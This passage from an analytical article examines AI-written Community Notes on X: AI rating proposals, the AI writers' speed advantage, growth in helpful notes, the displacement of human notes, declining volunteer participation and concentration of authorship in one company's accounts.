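Purnell suggests having AI systems rate notes too, using several models that represent different political viewpoints and giving their ratings less weight than people's. Li and colleagues would leave the decision to people but let AI help them, for example by having one model argue against a note and another argue for it. AI raters trained on past human ratings would add little independent judgment, because the Community Writer already selects its drafts with models trained on those ratings. A bad note that scored well with one such model would probably score well with the next. Help with checking sources seems more useful, as long as raters don't simply adopt the AI's verdict.

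### Faster notes, and the people who used to write them

AI writers with a good record get earlier access to posts as well as a larger quota. All AI writers can see the roughly 430 posts a day with the most requests for a note, but half of those posts are already at least ten hours old. The best performers can also see a list of about 24,000 posts a day, a tenth of which arrive within nine minutes of publication. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time.

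Speed matters because reposts fall by 46% after a note appears, according to earlier research that Miller and colleagues cite. AI writers save time by writing notes sooner, but their notes aren't rated any faster. Purnell found that the median note took about six hours to get a verdict whether a person or an AI had written it.

Coverage has also grown. X displayed 86% more new helpful notes per day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) saw community systems as a way to cover more claims than they could check themselves, but worried about uneven quality, bias and slow publication.

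Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work. They point out that 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a person, and 30% had none proposed by an AI. But someone who sees a good AI note has little reason to write another, so people might have covered some of the 42% if there had been no AI notes.

The September figures suggest that AI notes have replaced some human ones. For every 100 new helpful notes X displayed a day before AI writers arrived, it displayed 186 a year later. The Community Writer produced 55% of the 186, or about 102, leaving at most 84 for everybody else. Helpful notes by people therefore fell by at least 16%, though the two figures cover slightly different weeks and AI may not have caused the whole fall. Even if it did, the Community Writer's 102 notes far outnumbered the 16 lost.

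Li and colleagues feared that people would stop contributing once AI wrote most of the notes. Human participation was already weakening. Indicator reported that in each month of 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note, and that the number mostly declined in 2025. Of the writers who started in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

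People wrote more notes in the first months of the AI programme, going from about 2,000 a day in September 2025 to at least 2,300 in March 2026, according to Purnell's data. Total enrolment also grew, from almost 1.3 million in 2025 to 1.4 million in March 2026. Neither figure measures how many people were still active, because a few busy writers can produce many notes and enrolment includes people who have left. The March figures also predate the Community Writer's dominance.

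The later fall in visible human notes could discourage writers further. Indicator compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the threshold for display with those whose note fell just short, and found that having the note displayed made them 5% more likely to write again. That effect is small, so losing some visibility probably wouldn't drive people away quickly. Discouraging writers would matter more if they also stopped rating notes, because the AI writers depend on their ratings.

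Li and colleagues also expected AI notes to converge on one inoffensive style. The AI notes in Li and Bakker's test were longer than human ones, harder to read and less hostile, but the test covered only one AI writer, so it can't show whether different systems are becoming alike. There is clearer evidence that authorship is concentrated, since six accounts run by one company, using two related models, now write most of the notes that the public sees. Thousands of volunteers may cover a subject that one of them overlooks, but raters can't make up for what the Community Writer overlooks, because they can only approve or reject notes that somebody has written.
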